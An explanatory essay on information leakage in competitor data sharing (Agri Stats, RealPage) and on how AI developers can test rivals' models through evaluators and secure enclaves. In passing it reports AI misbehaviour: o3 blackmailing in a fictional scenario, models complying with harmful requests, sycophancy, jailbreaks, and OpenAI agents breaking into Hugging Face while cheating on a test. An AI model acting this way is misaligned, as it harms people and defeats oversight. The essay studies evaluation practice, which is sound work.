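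Statisticians use the *p-percent rule* to test whether a published total reveals too much about one firm. Call the total T and the two largest contributions x1 and x2. The total is unsafe if T − x1 − x2 is less than p per cent of x1. The second-largest firm can estimate x1 most closely, because it can subtract its own large contribution from the total. Its estimate is too high by the sum of the remaining firms' contributions, so the rule requires that sum to be at least p per cent of x1.

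Suppose Alder sells 600 units, Birch 250 and Cedar 150. Birch subtracts its 250 from the total of 1,000 and learns that Alder sells at most 750. That limit is 150 units, or 25 per cent, above Alder's actual sales, so the total passes the test if p is 20 but fails if p is 30. Alder's estimate of Birch's sales, made the same way, would be 400 units, which is 60 per cent too high.

Whoever publishes the total should keep p secret. If Birch knows that the total passed a 20 per cent test, it knows that Cedar sells at least a fifth as much as Alder. Birch can then work out that Alder sells at most 750 / 1.2 = 625 units, only about 4 per cent above the true figure.

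The rule also assumes that Birch knows nothing about Cedar. If Birch's sales staff are confident that Cedar sells at least 100 units, they can lower their ceiling for Alder to 650. If Birch and Cedar share their sales figures with each other, they can work out Alder's sales exactly. The same method works in a larger pool, but more firms have to cooperate.

Someone still has to decide how accurate an estimate can be before it reveals too much. An estimate of Birch's price that might be 25 per cent too high would be almost useless to a rival bidder, who probably already knows the price more accurately than that. But an estimate of Birch's spare capacity with the same error might be quite useful.

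### Comparing two reports

A report that passes the test can still expose a firm if somebody publishes a similar one. Suppose six suppliers sell 3,000 units at an average price of $103. A second report covers the five that also serve hospitals, all except Birch. They sell 2,600 units at an average of $105. Anyone with both reports can calculate that Birch sells 400 units at an average of $90.

The six firms' revenue is 3,000 × $103 = $309,000, and the five firms' revenue is 2,600 × $105 = $273,000. The difference is $36,000 for 400 units, so Birch charges $90 per unit. Statisticians call this *differencing*. A customer or a journalist who contributed no data could do the same subtraction.

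A lawyer who checked either report alone would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, she would have to compare it with every earlier report on the same firms, including those another lawyer had cleared. The risk is greater when readers can choose which firms a special version includes, because they can order two versions that differ by only one firm.

Firms can also expose themselves by joining or leaving a pool. If Birch drops out in March and total sales fall from 3,000 units to about 2,600, the other members can guess its sales, though less precisely, because their own sales also change from month to month.

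### Yes-or-no answers

Releasing no figures at all seems safer. Suppose an inspector has scored Birch's plant for reliability on a whole-number scale from 1 to 100, and Alder may ask only whether the score is above some threshold. One answer reveals very little, but each further answer can halve the range. If the score is 37, the questions might go like this:

| Is the score above... | Answer | Scores still possible |
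|---|---|---|
| 50? | No | 1 to 50 |
| 25? | Yes | 26 to 50 |
| 38? | No | 26 to 38 |
| 32? | Yes | 33 to 38 |
| 35? | Yes | 36 to 38 |
| 37? | No | 36 or 37 |
| 36? | Yes | 37 |

Alder can always find the exact score from seven yes-or-no answers if it chooses its thresholds well, because seven answers have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, more than the 100 possible scores. The Danish sugar-beet auction found its price in the same way, but its organisers wanted everyone to learn it.

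Alder can get the same result without openly choosing a threshold. If a program tells it only whether its own price is higher than Birch's, Alder can submit a different price each time. The firms therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers. If Alder splits the range evenly each time, at least 12 scores would still be possible after three questions. The limit should apply to Alder as a whole, since two colleagues with three questions each could pool their answers.

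### The 1996 safe harbour

American enforcers once set numerical limits for aggregated reports. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* created an "antitrust safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages in health care. The agencies promised not to challenge a survey, absent extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

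- A third party managed it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it.
- Nobody could identify a particular provider's prices or wages from the results.

The limits on contributors do well under the p-percent rule. In the worst case, the two largest firms each supply 25 per cent of the total. If one subtracts its own share to estimate the other's, the remaining 75 per cent is three times the true figure. The limits don't prevent differencing, however. The two reports that exposed Birch could both have met the limits, since the first covered six firms, the second covered five, and no firm needed to have more than a quarter of the sales. Only the last condition would have ruled out the pair, and only if somebody had compared the two reports.

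The agencies argued that such surveys can help patients. A hospital that learns what others charge can price its services more competitively, and one that learns what others pay can offer wages that attract better staff. Purchasers can use the results to make better decisions. The agencies described their conditions as a "careful balancing" of these benefits against the risk of collusion. Fixed limits are also practical, because a small hospital can check whether it meets them without hiring an economist.

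The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission have since withdrawn their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), and the Department has stamped its copy "Withdrawn". In its May 2026 account of information exchange, the Department says that even averages and anonymous data can harm competition, and that the degree of risk from detailed or recent data depends on the market. That view is hard to reconcile with fixed limits. Data several months old may still describe current prices if customers renew their contracts only once or twice a year. Birch, for example, renegotiates its caustic soda price annually.

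The three-month rule looks like the hardest of the old limits to defend. The figures in the Danish concrete newsletter were also about three months old, and prices rose anyway, although the newsletter named individual plants and so would have failed the other conditions. The limits on contributors are better at hiding one firm's figures in a single report. But none of the conditions addresses the possibility that sharing an average could raise prices even if nobody works out whose figures went into it.

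### How meat processors identified each other

That possibility and the use of arithmetic to identify companies both came up in litigation over Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected data from processors that accounted for at least 90 per cent of American chicken sales and most of the pork and turkey markets. It took the figures directly from the processors' accounting systems and sent back detailed reports that hid the names of companies and plants. It refused to sell those reports to supermarkets and restaurants. The Department of Justice sued in 2023, and six states joined the case. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) reprints the complaint.

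For each cut of meat, a weekly report listed a processor's own sales volume and average price alongside the same two figures for the industry. Alder needed these numbers to work out Birch's price. In the complaint's example, eight companies sold marinated chicken drumsticks in a large tray pack, so a processor that subtracted its own sales would have found only the average price of the other seven. But some products had as few as two sellers, and for those the same subtraction would have given the other seller's average price.

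The reports also ranked each processor by price. The processor in the example ranked seventh of eight, so it knew that six competitors were charging more and one was charging less. It could learn more by changing its price and checking whether its rank changed. If it raised its price by three cents and moved up to sixth, it could guess that one competitor's price lay between its old and new prices, provided that nobody else had changed theirs.

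According to the complaint, processors didn't need such experiments, because they could often identify companies and plants from the details. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that once he had identified a plant in the profit report, he could find it in the others. Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, so he could search the other reports for the same number. Suppose an analyst recognises an anonymous plant in one report from some unusual feature, and its feed cost is 31.4827 cents a pound. If she finds 31.4827 in a second report, she knows whose wages or output appear there. Rounding to whole cents would have made many such matches ambiguous.

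The complaint describes this as routine work. Tyson held regular meetings to identify competitors' pork plants and called this the "naming process". An employee of Mountaire, a chicken company, considered identifying competitors one of her official duties. A Butterball employee boasted that he could pick out the companies in a turkey ranking "with 100% certainty". In December 2015 Cargill had a spreadsheet that tracked the turkey prices of four named competitors.

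Agri Stats made this easier by listing the participating companies and plants at the front of its reports. At least one subscriber threatened to cancel some reports if Agri Stats removed the lists. The lists also showed when a company had left, so subscribers would have known when to try calculating its figures from the change in the totals. When Seaboard temporarily dropped out of the pork reports in 2017, a vice president at Smithfield asked when it would return. The complaint doesn't allege that anyone calculated Seaboard's figures this way.

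Cargill once learned how its prices compared with a rival's without having to unmask a report. A Cargill employee wrote to her account manager at Agri Stats about complaints that its ground turkey was too expensive. The account manager replied with comparisons for individual supermarket chains and said, for example, that one Cargill product cost Walmart about 20 cents more than the other main supplier's. Masking doesn't protect a firm's data if the person who runs the pool answers questions about what is in it. Alder and Birch's independent agent could reveal the same kind of information in a phone call.

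These are the government's allegations, and Agri Stats settled before trial without admitting them. But Judge Thomas Durkin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had noted similar evidence in a private case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2023). There was evidence that some chicken companies identified others by comparing different parts of the reports and using their knowledge of the industry, and that some companies exchanged reports. Each company's copy left its own supply figures visible, so two companies that swapped copies could see each other's figures.

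Durkin nevertheless granted Agri Stats' own motion for summary judgment on the Sherman Act claims in that case. In *In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation*, Judge Sunil Harjani of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected claims that five turkey processors had broken the law simply by exchanging information through Agri Stats. He let the plaintiffs take three of the five to trial on a separate claim that they had conspired to cut production. A court can therefore rule that an exchange wasn't unlawful even after hearing that readers identified individual companies in a report. In the government's case, MLex (2026) reports that Judge John Tunheim refused in February to rule for Agri Stats without a trial, because too many facts were in dispute.

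### Harm without unmasking

Some of the most damaging conduct in the complaint didn't depend on knowing which competitor charged what. In January 2010 Tyson found that its prices for fresh chicken in tray packs were 3.8 cents a pound below the national average in Agri Stats' reports. It told its sales staff to close the gap and measured their progress every week. By May 2012 Tyson had raised its average price for these products by more than 20 per cent. Tyson could infer from the national average that a customer who objected to an increase would probably have to pay more elsewhere.

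Marc Rysman, an economist who testified for the government, tested whether processors used the reports only to raise prices. In a competitive market, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low ones rise. According to the Department of Justice, he found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports showed was low as to cut one they showed was high. He also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent, after processors stopped taking part in the reports.

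Rysman tried to account for other influences on prices, but those reports stopped in late 2019, shortly before the pandemic disrupted the meat trade, so the estimates are probably less certain than their decimal places suggest. No court ruled on them after a trial. They measure the effect of everything Agri Stats did, including advising processors on which prices to raise, so they don't show how much of the increase came from identifying individual companies. But Tyson's campaign suggests that hiding each company's identity perfectly would have left much of the problem in place.

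### What the Agri Stats settlement requires

Under the proposed settlement, Agri Stats must stop issuing its sales reports. It may still report production and costs, mostly as averages, but it can't rank the contributing companies, list them or say how many there are. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office explains in *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (2026) that the bans on lists and rankings are meant to stop companies from seeing exactly how they compare with competitors. Anyone may buy most of the reports, so supermarkets will no longer have to negotiate without them.

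The numerical limits are looser than those of 1996. If a report covers at least half of US sales in its segment, each total or average must combine data from at least three processors, and none may supply more than 70 per cent of the data. Agri Stats' subsidiary, EMI, may still publish chicken prices that anyone can buy. If it adds a product category, at least five processors must sell the product and none may have more than half of the sales. The p-percent rule shows how little these limits guarantee for a published total:

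| Limits | Worst case, as shares of the total | Second firm's overestimate of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1996: five firms, none above 25% | 25, 25, 25, 24, 1 | 200% |
| EMI's new categories: five firms, none above 50% | 50, 47, 1, 1, 1 | 6% |
| Agri Stats' other reports: three firms, none above 70% | 70, 29, 1 | 1.4% |

In the last row, the second firm subtracts its 29 from 100 and gets 71, when the true figure is 70. Few reports will come this close to the limits. A reader would also first have to know who the contributors are, although people who have worked in the industry for years may know that without a list.

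The limits have other gaps. Agri Stats may publish an average for each quarter of the plants in a report. Each average must cover at least three plants, but a single company could own all three. The limits also apply to each report separately, and Agri Stats can sell both a general version and special versions for groups of similar plants, so differencing remains possible. Agri Stats may prohibit buyers from identifying the companies in a report, but it would have trouble checking what buyers do in their own offices.

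The figures must also be at least 45 days old on average, so data for February can't appear before 1 April. Data that reflect a production decision, such as how many breeding chicks a company has placed on farms, must wait at least 90 days after the decision. This delay conceals less than it seems to, because the chicks don't start laying eggs until about six months after placement. A reader who sees the figure after 90 days still has roughly three months before the first eggs, and longer before any extra chicken reaches the shops.

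The Department of Justice relies on the combination of older data, public sale and the removal of plant-level figures, along with a monitor that Agri Stats pays for. It doesn't claim that any one of these limits would be enough. The monitor could close some of the gaps by comparing reports before they go out. Agri Stats has to give 60 days' notice before introducing a new kind of report, but not before adding an average to an existing one.

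The parties filed the settlement on 7 May 2026 and corrected it eight days later. Tunheim can make it final only after a 60-day public comment period, which opened in June, and only if he finds that it serves the public interest. His interim order of 18 May requires Agri Stats to follow the terms while he decides. According to *Agri Stats Antitrust Deal Includes End To Benchmark Reports* (Konnath, 2026), the company had already agreed in March to stop or change its benchmarking reports under proposed settlements of three private cases.

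### RealPage and the age of data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The software used confidential data from competing landlords, who received recommendations rather than reports on each other's rents. A recommendation can still reveal a single rival's rent. Suppose a program recommended the midpoint between a landlord's rent and the rent at the only similar building nearby. A landlord who charged $2,000 and received a recommendation of $2,050 could work out that the other charged $2,100. Real software uses far more data and a more complicated formula, so reversing it would be much harder. But as with Tyson's average, a landlord can raise rents towards the recommended figure without knowing whose data produced it.

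The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, after ProPublica's reporting in 2022 had prompted dozens of tenants to sue. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. A lawyer for RealPage said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats.

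The settlement, filed in November 2025, bars RealPage, with limited exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent for a particular property. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage may use such data to train the models that predict supply and demand, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease that is still in effect.

The condition about leases excludes rents that tenants are still paying, which a fixed age limit can miss. A two-year lease signed 14 months ago, for example, would pass the 12-month test even though its rent is still current. Alder and Birch could likewise keep a contract price out of their reports until the contract has ended. They would still have to watch for prices that barely change on renewal, because an expired contract might then reveal the current price almost exactly.

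A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

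## What carries over to evaluating a rival's AI model

Suppose an AI developer, A, has written 500 harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, to test whether a model refuses them. Its rival, B, has a new, unreleased model. Both want to know how B's model does on A's test. But A doesn't want to show B the requests, because B could train the model to pass the test. B doesn't want to hand over the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run the model.

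If the questions leak, the score becomes misleading. Suppose B's model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests, so it should refuse about 400 of A's 500. If 150 of the questions get into B's training data and the model learns to refuse them all, it will refuse 150 + 0.8 × 350 = 430, or 86 per cent, but it will be no safer against any request outside those 150.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data without anyone cheating, because developers train models on far more text than anyone could read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. It also mentions a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. A therefore also needs to know that the model it tests is the one B will use.

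A's own staff could send the questions to B's model. The two developers could instead hire an outside evaluator, or run the test in a secure enclave that releases one agreed result. These options roughly match the three views of how a merger partner's data should be read: by vetted employees, by outsiders or by computer.

### A's staff test B's model

The easiest way for A to test B's model is through an *API*, which lets A's software send requests to the model on B's servers. B keeps its weights, and A sees only the answers. However, B's servers receive every question in readable form, so A has to trust B not to store the questions.

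OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in June and July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Each also relaxed some filters around its own models that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic couldn't run the tests that require a model's private reasoning. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings.

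Anthropic had one of its Claude models play users and invent situations in thousands of simulated conversations, and had Claude score the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Anthropic expected with clearly harmful requests, such as those for bomb recipes or help planning attacks on sporting events. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, often matched or beat Anthropic's best models. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a fictional scenario that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

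OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at not revealing a password placed in their instructions. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. On questions that test whether a model invents facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

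Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software it had built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. One of OpenAI's tests was probably easier for Claude, because OpenAI's testers had found the trick prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models. Even honest rivals can therefore produce scores that the other side has good reason to dispute.

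The exercise is good evidence that competitors will test each other's models and publish results that don't flatter their own. It's weak evidence that they can keep secrets while doing so, because the public could already use the models and Anthropic was releasing many of its test materials anyway. Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. They think publishing the tests would scale better, but published questions are easier to train on.

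If B's model were unreleased, A's staff would learn what B was about to sell. They might use that knowledge to plan A's next product, as Martin Marietta used information from friendly merger talks to prepare a hostile bid. B's staff could also leak A's questions by accident, as Samsung's lawyers leaked Apple's licence terms. For example, an engineer might copy a month of server logs into a training set without knowing that A's questions were in them.

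The answers are valuable too, because a developer can train its model on a competitor's output. Anthropic's main set of conversations contained about 26,000 replies from the models it was testing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American companies now share information to detect Chinese competitors who copy their models in this way. A should therefore have to promise not to train on B's answers, and B would have trouble checking whether A kept the promise.

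### An outside evaluator serves both

If A and B hire an evaluator, A gives it the questions, B gives it access to the model, and both receive a report. Neither developer sees the other's secret, but the evaluator may see both. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for keeping test questions private, points out that the developers then rely on the evaluator to protect the model and to keep the questions out of its training data.

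The outside lawyers in the Samsung case missed a redaction and then failed to report the leak. An outside evaluator could make the same mistakes. It could also reveal one client's results while talking to another, as Agri Stats' account manager did when Cargill asked about its turkey prices. A shared evaluator can cause trouble for several clients at once. In 2026, incidents during tests at several AI developers involved the same outside contractor.

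Government institutes are natural candidates to evaluate rivals' models, because they don't sell models themselves. In 2023, leading developers pledged to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had given the institute any model before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a similar American institute test their models before and after release.

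These agreements were voluntary, and the institutes can't match the industry's pay. Haven notes that leading researchers in private companies can earn nearly $1 million a year. A government tester who has seen several companies' unreleased models may therefore get a tempting offer from one of them. The developers could ask for a cooling-off period, like the one that keeps clean team members out of pricing jobs, though that might make recruitment even harder.

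### Evaluators inside the developers

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator resembles an outside consultant in a merger, who needs the seller's records as well as its answers to a list of questions.

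In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Anthropic then named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture's staff would be able to observe training, talk to employees and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, several evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the developers they assess. By October Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

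OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, will study OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's safety tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Goodfire's work sounds more like consulting than independent evaluation, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff.

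Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff, provides their devices and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

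OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released, but it can state publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

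Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's staff can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

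Altman had promised more than this. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz calls the pilots valuable but well short of the pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety group, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

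An employee may also hesitate to contact outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Evaluators can't ask for a record they don't know exists, so it matters whether employees feel free to mention one.

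Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the assessors and choose which employees some of them speak to. These would be normal precautions in a merger. Birch would be careless to let Alder send anyone it liked into the data room, but Birch isn't trying to get a favorable assessment from Alder's clean team. A developer that can reject an evaluator's staff to protect its secrets can also use that power to avoid a strict examiner. Clean-team controls protect the company that discloses information, but an evaluation also has to protect its readers from being misled by that company.

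Mother Jones also reports that outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site in total, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. The longer pilots should ease the shortage of time, but they are poorly suited to A's original problem. Transluce may run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models, but it will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. If A lent Transluce its secret questions for such a visit, A would probably have to trust B's computers with them.

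### The test runs in a secure enclave

An enclave can in principle hide the questions from B and the weights from A. Trask and colleagues tried this with a commercial model in 2026. They believe it was the first time anyone had protected both one organisation's leading-class model and another's closed test. Most of them work for Google or OpenMined, which makes the software they used.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier rehearsal by Britain's institute, Anthropic and OpenMined. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on a public set of biology questions, so there were no secrets to protect. Once they had loaded everything into the enclave, the test took less than two hours.

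In the new pilot, Google loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on its own cloud service. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, sent in encrypted questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, drawn from a reserve that no model had processed. AVERI's staff then decrypted and assessed the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

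Before sending anything into an enclave, each side normally reads the program that will handle its data. That was the hard part here, because the code that runs Google's model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's scoring code might too. The designers' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. For example, the list would allow adding two tables of numbers but not sending data over a network. An evaluator could then be fairly sure that the hidden code wasn't copying its questions.

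Rewriting Gemini's code to use only public components was too much engineering for Google to finish in time, so AVERI knowingly accepted an arrangement in which it couldn't inspect everything. It also relied on Google to sign and verify the enclave's reports about which software was running. Google, whose model was being tested, therefore owned the machine, supplied code that nobody outside could read and vouched for the set-up. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, which meant that AVERI's questions still depended on Google's good faith.

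Their claim that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's maker to see inside also looks too strong, because the physical attacks of 2025 didn't need the maker's help. Direct rivals would therefore still want a neutral company to host the machine.

The pilot released more than a single agreed result, because AVERI's staff read the answers. This did Google little harm, since AVERI doesn't build competing models. B would probably want A to receive only a score, but then a program inside the enclave would have to grade the answers, and such programs make mistakes. In one of OpenAI's 2025 jailbreak tests, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. If an enclave had released only the score and deleted the answers, Anthropic could not have shown that the score was wrong.

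A and B could let a neutral evaluator read a random sample of the answers before the enclave deletes them. They would also have to limit how often A can run the test, because several scores together can reveal information that a single score doesn't, as with the yes-or-no questions about Birch's plant.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. They used a single graphics processor and plan to extend the method to clusters, because the largest models need many machines working together. It will therefore be some time before a company can evaluate a rival's leading model in an enclave.

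### Clean-team controls and their counterparts

Most of the controls in a clean team agreement have a recognisable counterpart in a model test:

| Clean-team control | Counterpart in a model test | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Counsel vets the members | The developer approves the evaluator's staff | Whether a rejection protects secrets or avoids scrutiny |
| A data room without downloads | On-site devices or an enclave | Which models and records the evaluator may open |
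| Masked customer names | Encrypted questions and partly hidden code | Whether to accept code that nobody outside has read |
| Use only for the deal | No training on the questions or answers | Whether a later model benefited from them |
| Counsel clears the report | The developer requests redactions and the evaluator explains their effect | Whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassment |
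| An access log | A record of every question sent to the model | Who reads the log, and what looks suspicious |
| Destruction after the deal | Deletion of the enclave's contents and the transcripts | Whether the questions are safe to use again |
| Time away from pricing jobs | Time before evaluators may join a developer | How long is enough |
| An independent monitor | A board committee or an outside body that hears disputes | Whether to stop a test or publish over an objection |

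OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution, so some of these ideas are already in use. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense if the assessor's report explains how to make a model misbehave. But a company could also use it to put off bad news, so the agreement should set a date after which the evaluator can publish.

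### Where the comparison breaks down

The hardest problem for a clean team is that its members remember what they have seen. Nobody can memorise the weights of a large model, which may contain more than a trillion numbers, so someone would have to copy them, and software can block or record copying more easily than conversation. But a researcher who works at B for a month may still remember how B trained the model, and that might help A almost as much as the weights would.

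If someone copies the weights, no court can undo it. A delay like the one that helped Vulcan would be useless, because a stolen model works at once and its holder can make more copies. The model may lose its commercial value when better ones appear, but if it can help with a cyberattack today, it can probably still do so in two years. The victims might have no connection to A or B. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable weights of a leading model so that a test could stay secret, and developers are right to be that cautious.

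A good test question can stay useful for years but may become useless the day B sees it, whereas a leak of Birch's caustic soda price matters less every month. A should keep some questions in reserve and treat any that B's computers have handled in readable form as possibly compromised.

A can also check for leaks by writing 500 new requests of equal difficulty and comparing the scores. If B's model refuses 86 per cent of the old requests and 80 per cent of the new ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. With a clean team, Alder has no equally simple test for whether somebody has used a remembered price.

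Merging firms also expect to share everything within a year or so, which gives them a reason to cooperate but also tempts executives such as Altice's to start before the deal closes. Two AI developers have no closing date, so they lack that temptation. But the seller in a merger discloses its data because it wants to be paid, while B may gain nothing from letting A test its model. The barrier between A and B also has to last as long as they compete, like the one around Alder and Birch's joint plant.

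Merging firms know that an authority may read their e-mails, and this seems to have influenced EP's buyers more than the fines did. No authority routinely searches AI developers' files to see whether they have misused a rival's questions or answers. The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026, and California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, so officials may now see some internal records. But those actions are about safety, and investigators are unlikely to come across a misused test question by chance. A and B would need to give an auditor the right to search, and to agree in advance on what happens if she finds misuse.

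The result of a model test may also have to be made public. Alder's directors could work with a vague range of savings because they trusted the clean team and could ask it questions. People outside the two companies can't do that. If B publishes only that its model "passed", they won't know how hard the test was or what the evaluator couldn't see. More detail makes the result easier to believe, but it also gives competitors more information about the model and may help people attack it. Apollo and Transluce both negotiated the right to describe what they couldn't check, which is a sensible compromise because it reveals no secrets.

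Even a test that everyone trusts may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety research group Redwood Research said it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. A clean team can at least check its estimate of lorry trips against what happens after the merger.

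### Whether competition law gets in the way

OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, and some lawyers think antitrust law makes it hard to go further. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that companies avoid working together on safety because they fear an investigation. It quotes Anthropic saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that the main harm is that companies shrink, delay or never begin projects.

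Since the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines, companies have had to interpret the statutes and case law themselves. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complains that many lack the expertise to do so. This is more of a problem for small companies than for OpenAI or Google, which can afford excellent lawyers, but even those lawyers can't be certain how a court would apply the rule of reason to an exchange that no court has considered.

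The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. It accepts that the protection shouldn't cover agreements on prices or output, or exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. The limits in the 1996 safe harbour for hospital surveys were easy to follow but didn't stop readers from comparing reports, so a safe harbour for model tests would need to cover who receives the results as well as what they contain.

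Officials who are wary of an antitrust exemption for AI developers may not agree to a safe harbour either. Without a safe harbour, developers can still take their concerns to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division or ask it for a review letter like the drug makers'.

Existing law probably allows a well-designed test. A score for how often a model refuses harmful requests isn't a price, and finding dangerous flaws is a legitimate purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic published their exchange, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about model copying. Companies also have reasons other than antitrust law to avoid deeper tests, since joint exercises are a lot of work and developers don't like to show a rival their next product. The claim that antitrust law prevents these tests is therefore hard to check, because there is little evidence of why companies didn't start a project.

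Testing an unreleased model carries more legal risk. If A's product managers learn in May that B's new model is weak at programming and will launch in July, that could affect A's own prices and launch dates. The FTC objected when the heads of Bosley and Hair Club exchanged information about future products, even though it alleged no agreement. A and B can reduce this risk by sending the results only to safety staff and leaving out launch dates and any capabilities that the test doesn't need to measure.

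What the developers might do next carries much more legal risk. Suppose both models fail, and A and B agree to postpone their releases for six months. Customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the delay as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. A later analysis in Lawfare discusses this problem, because Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The drug makers avoided a similar problem by sharing facts about their plants and deciding separately whether to expand. A and B could likewise share a test result and decide separately whether to release their models, though each might then be reluctant to wait while the other went ahead.
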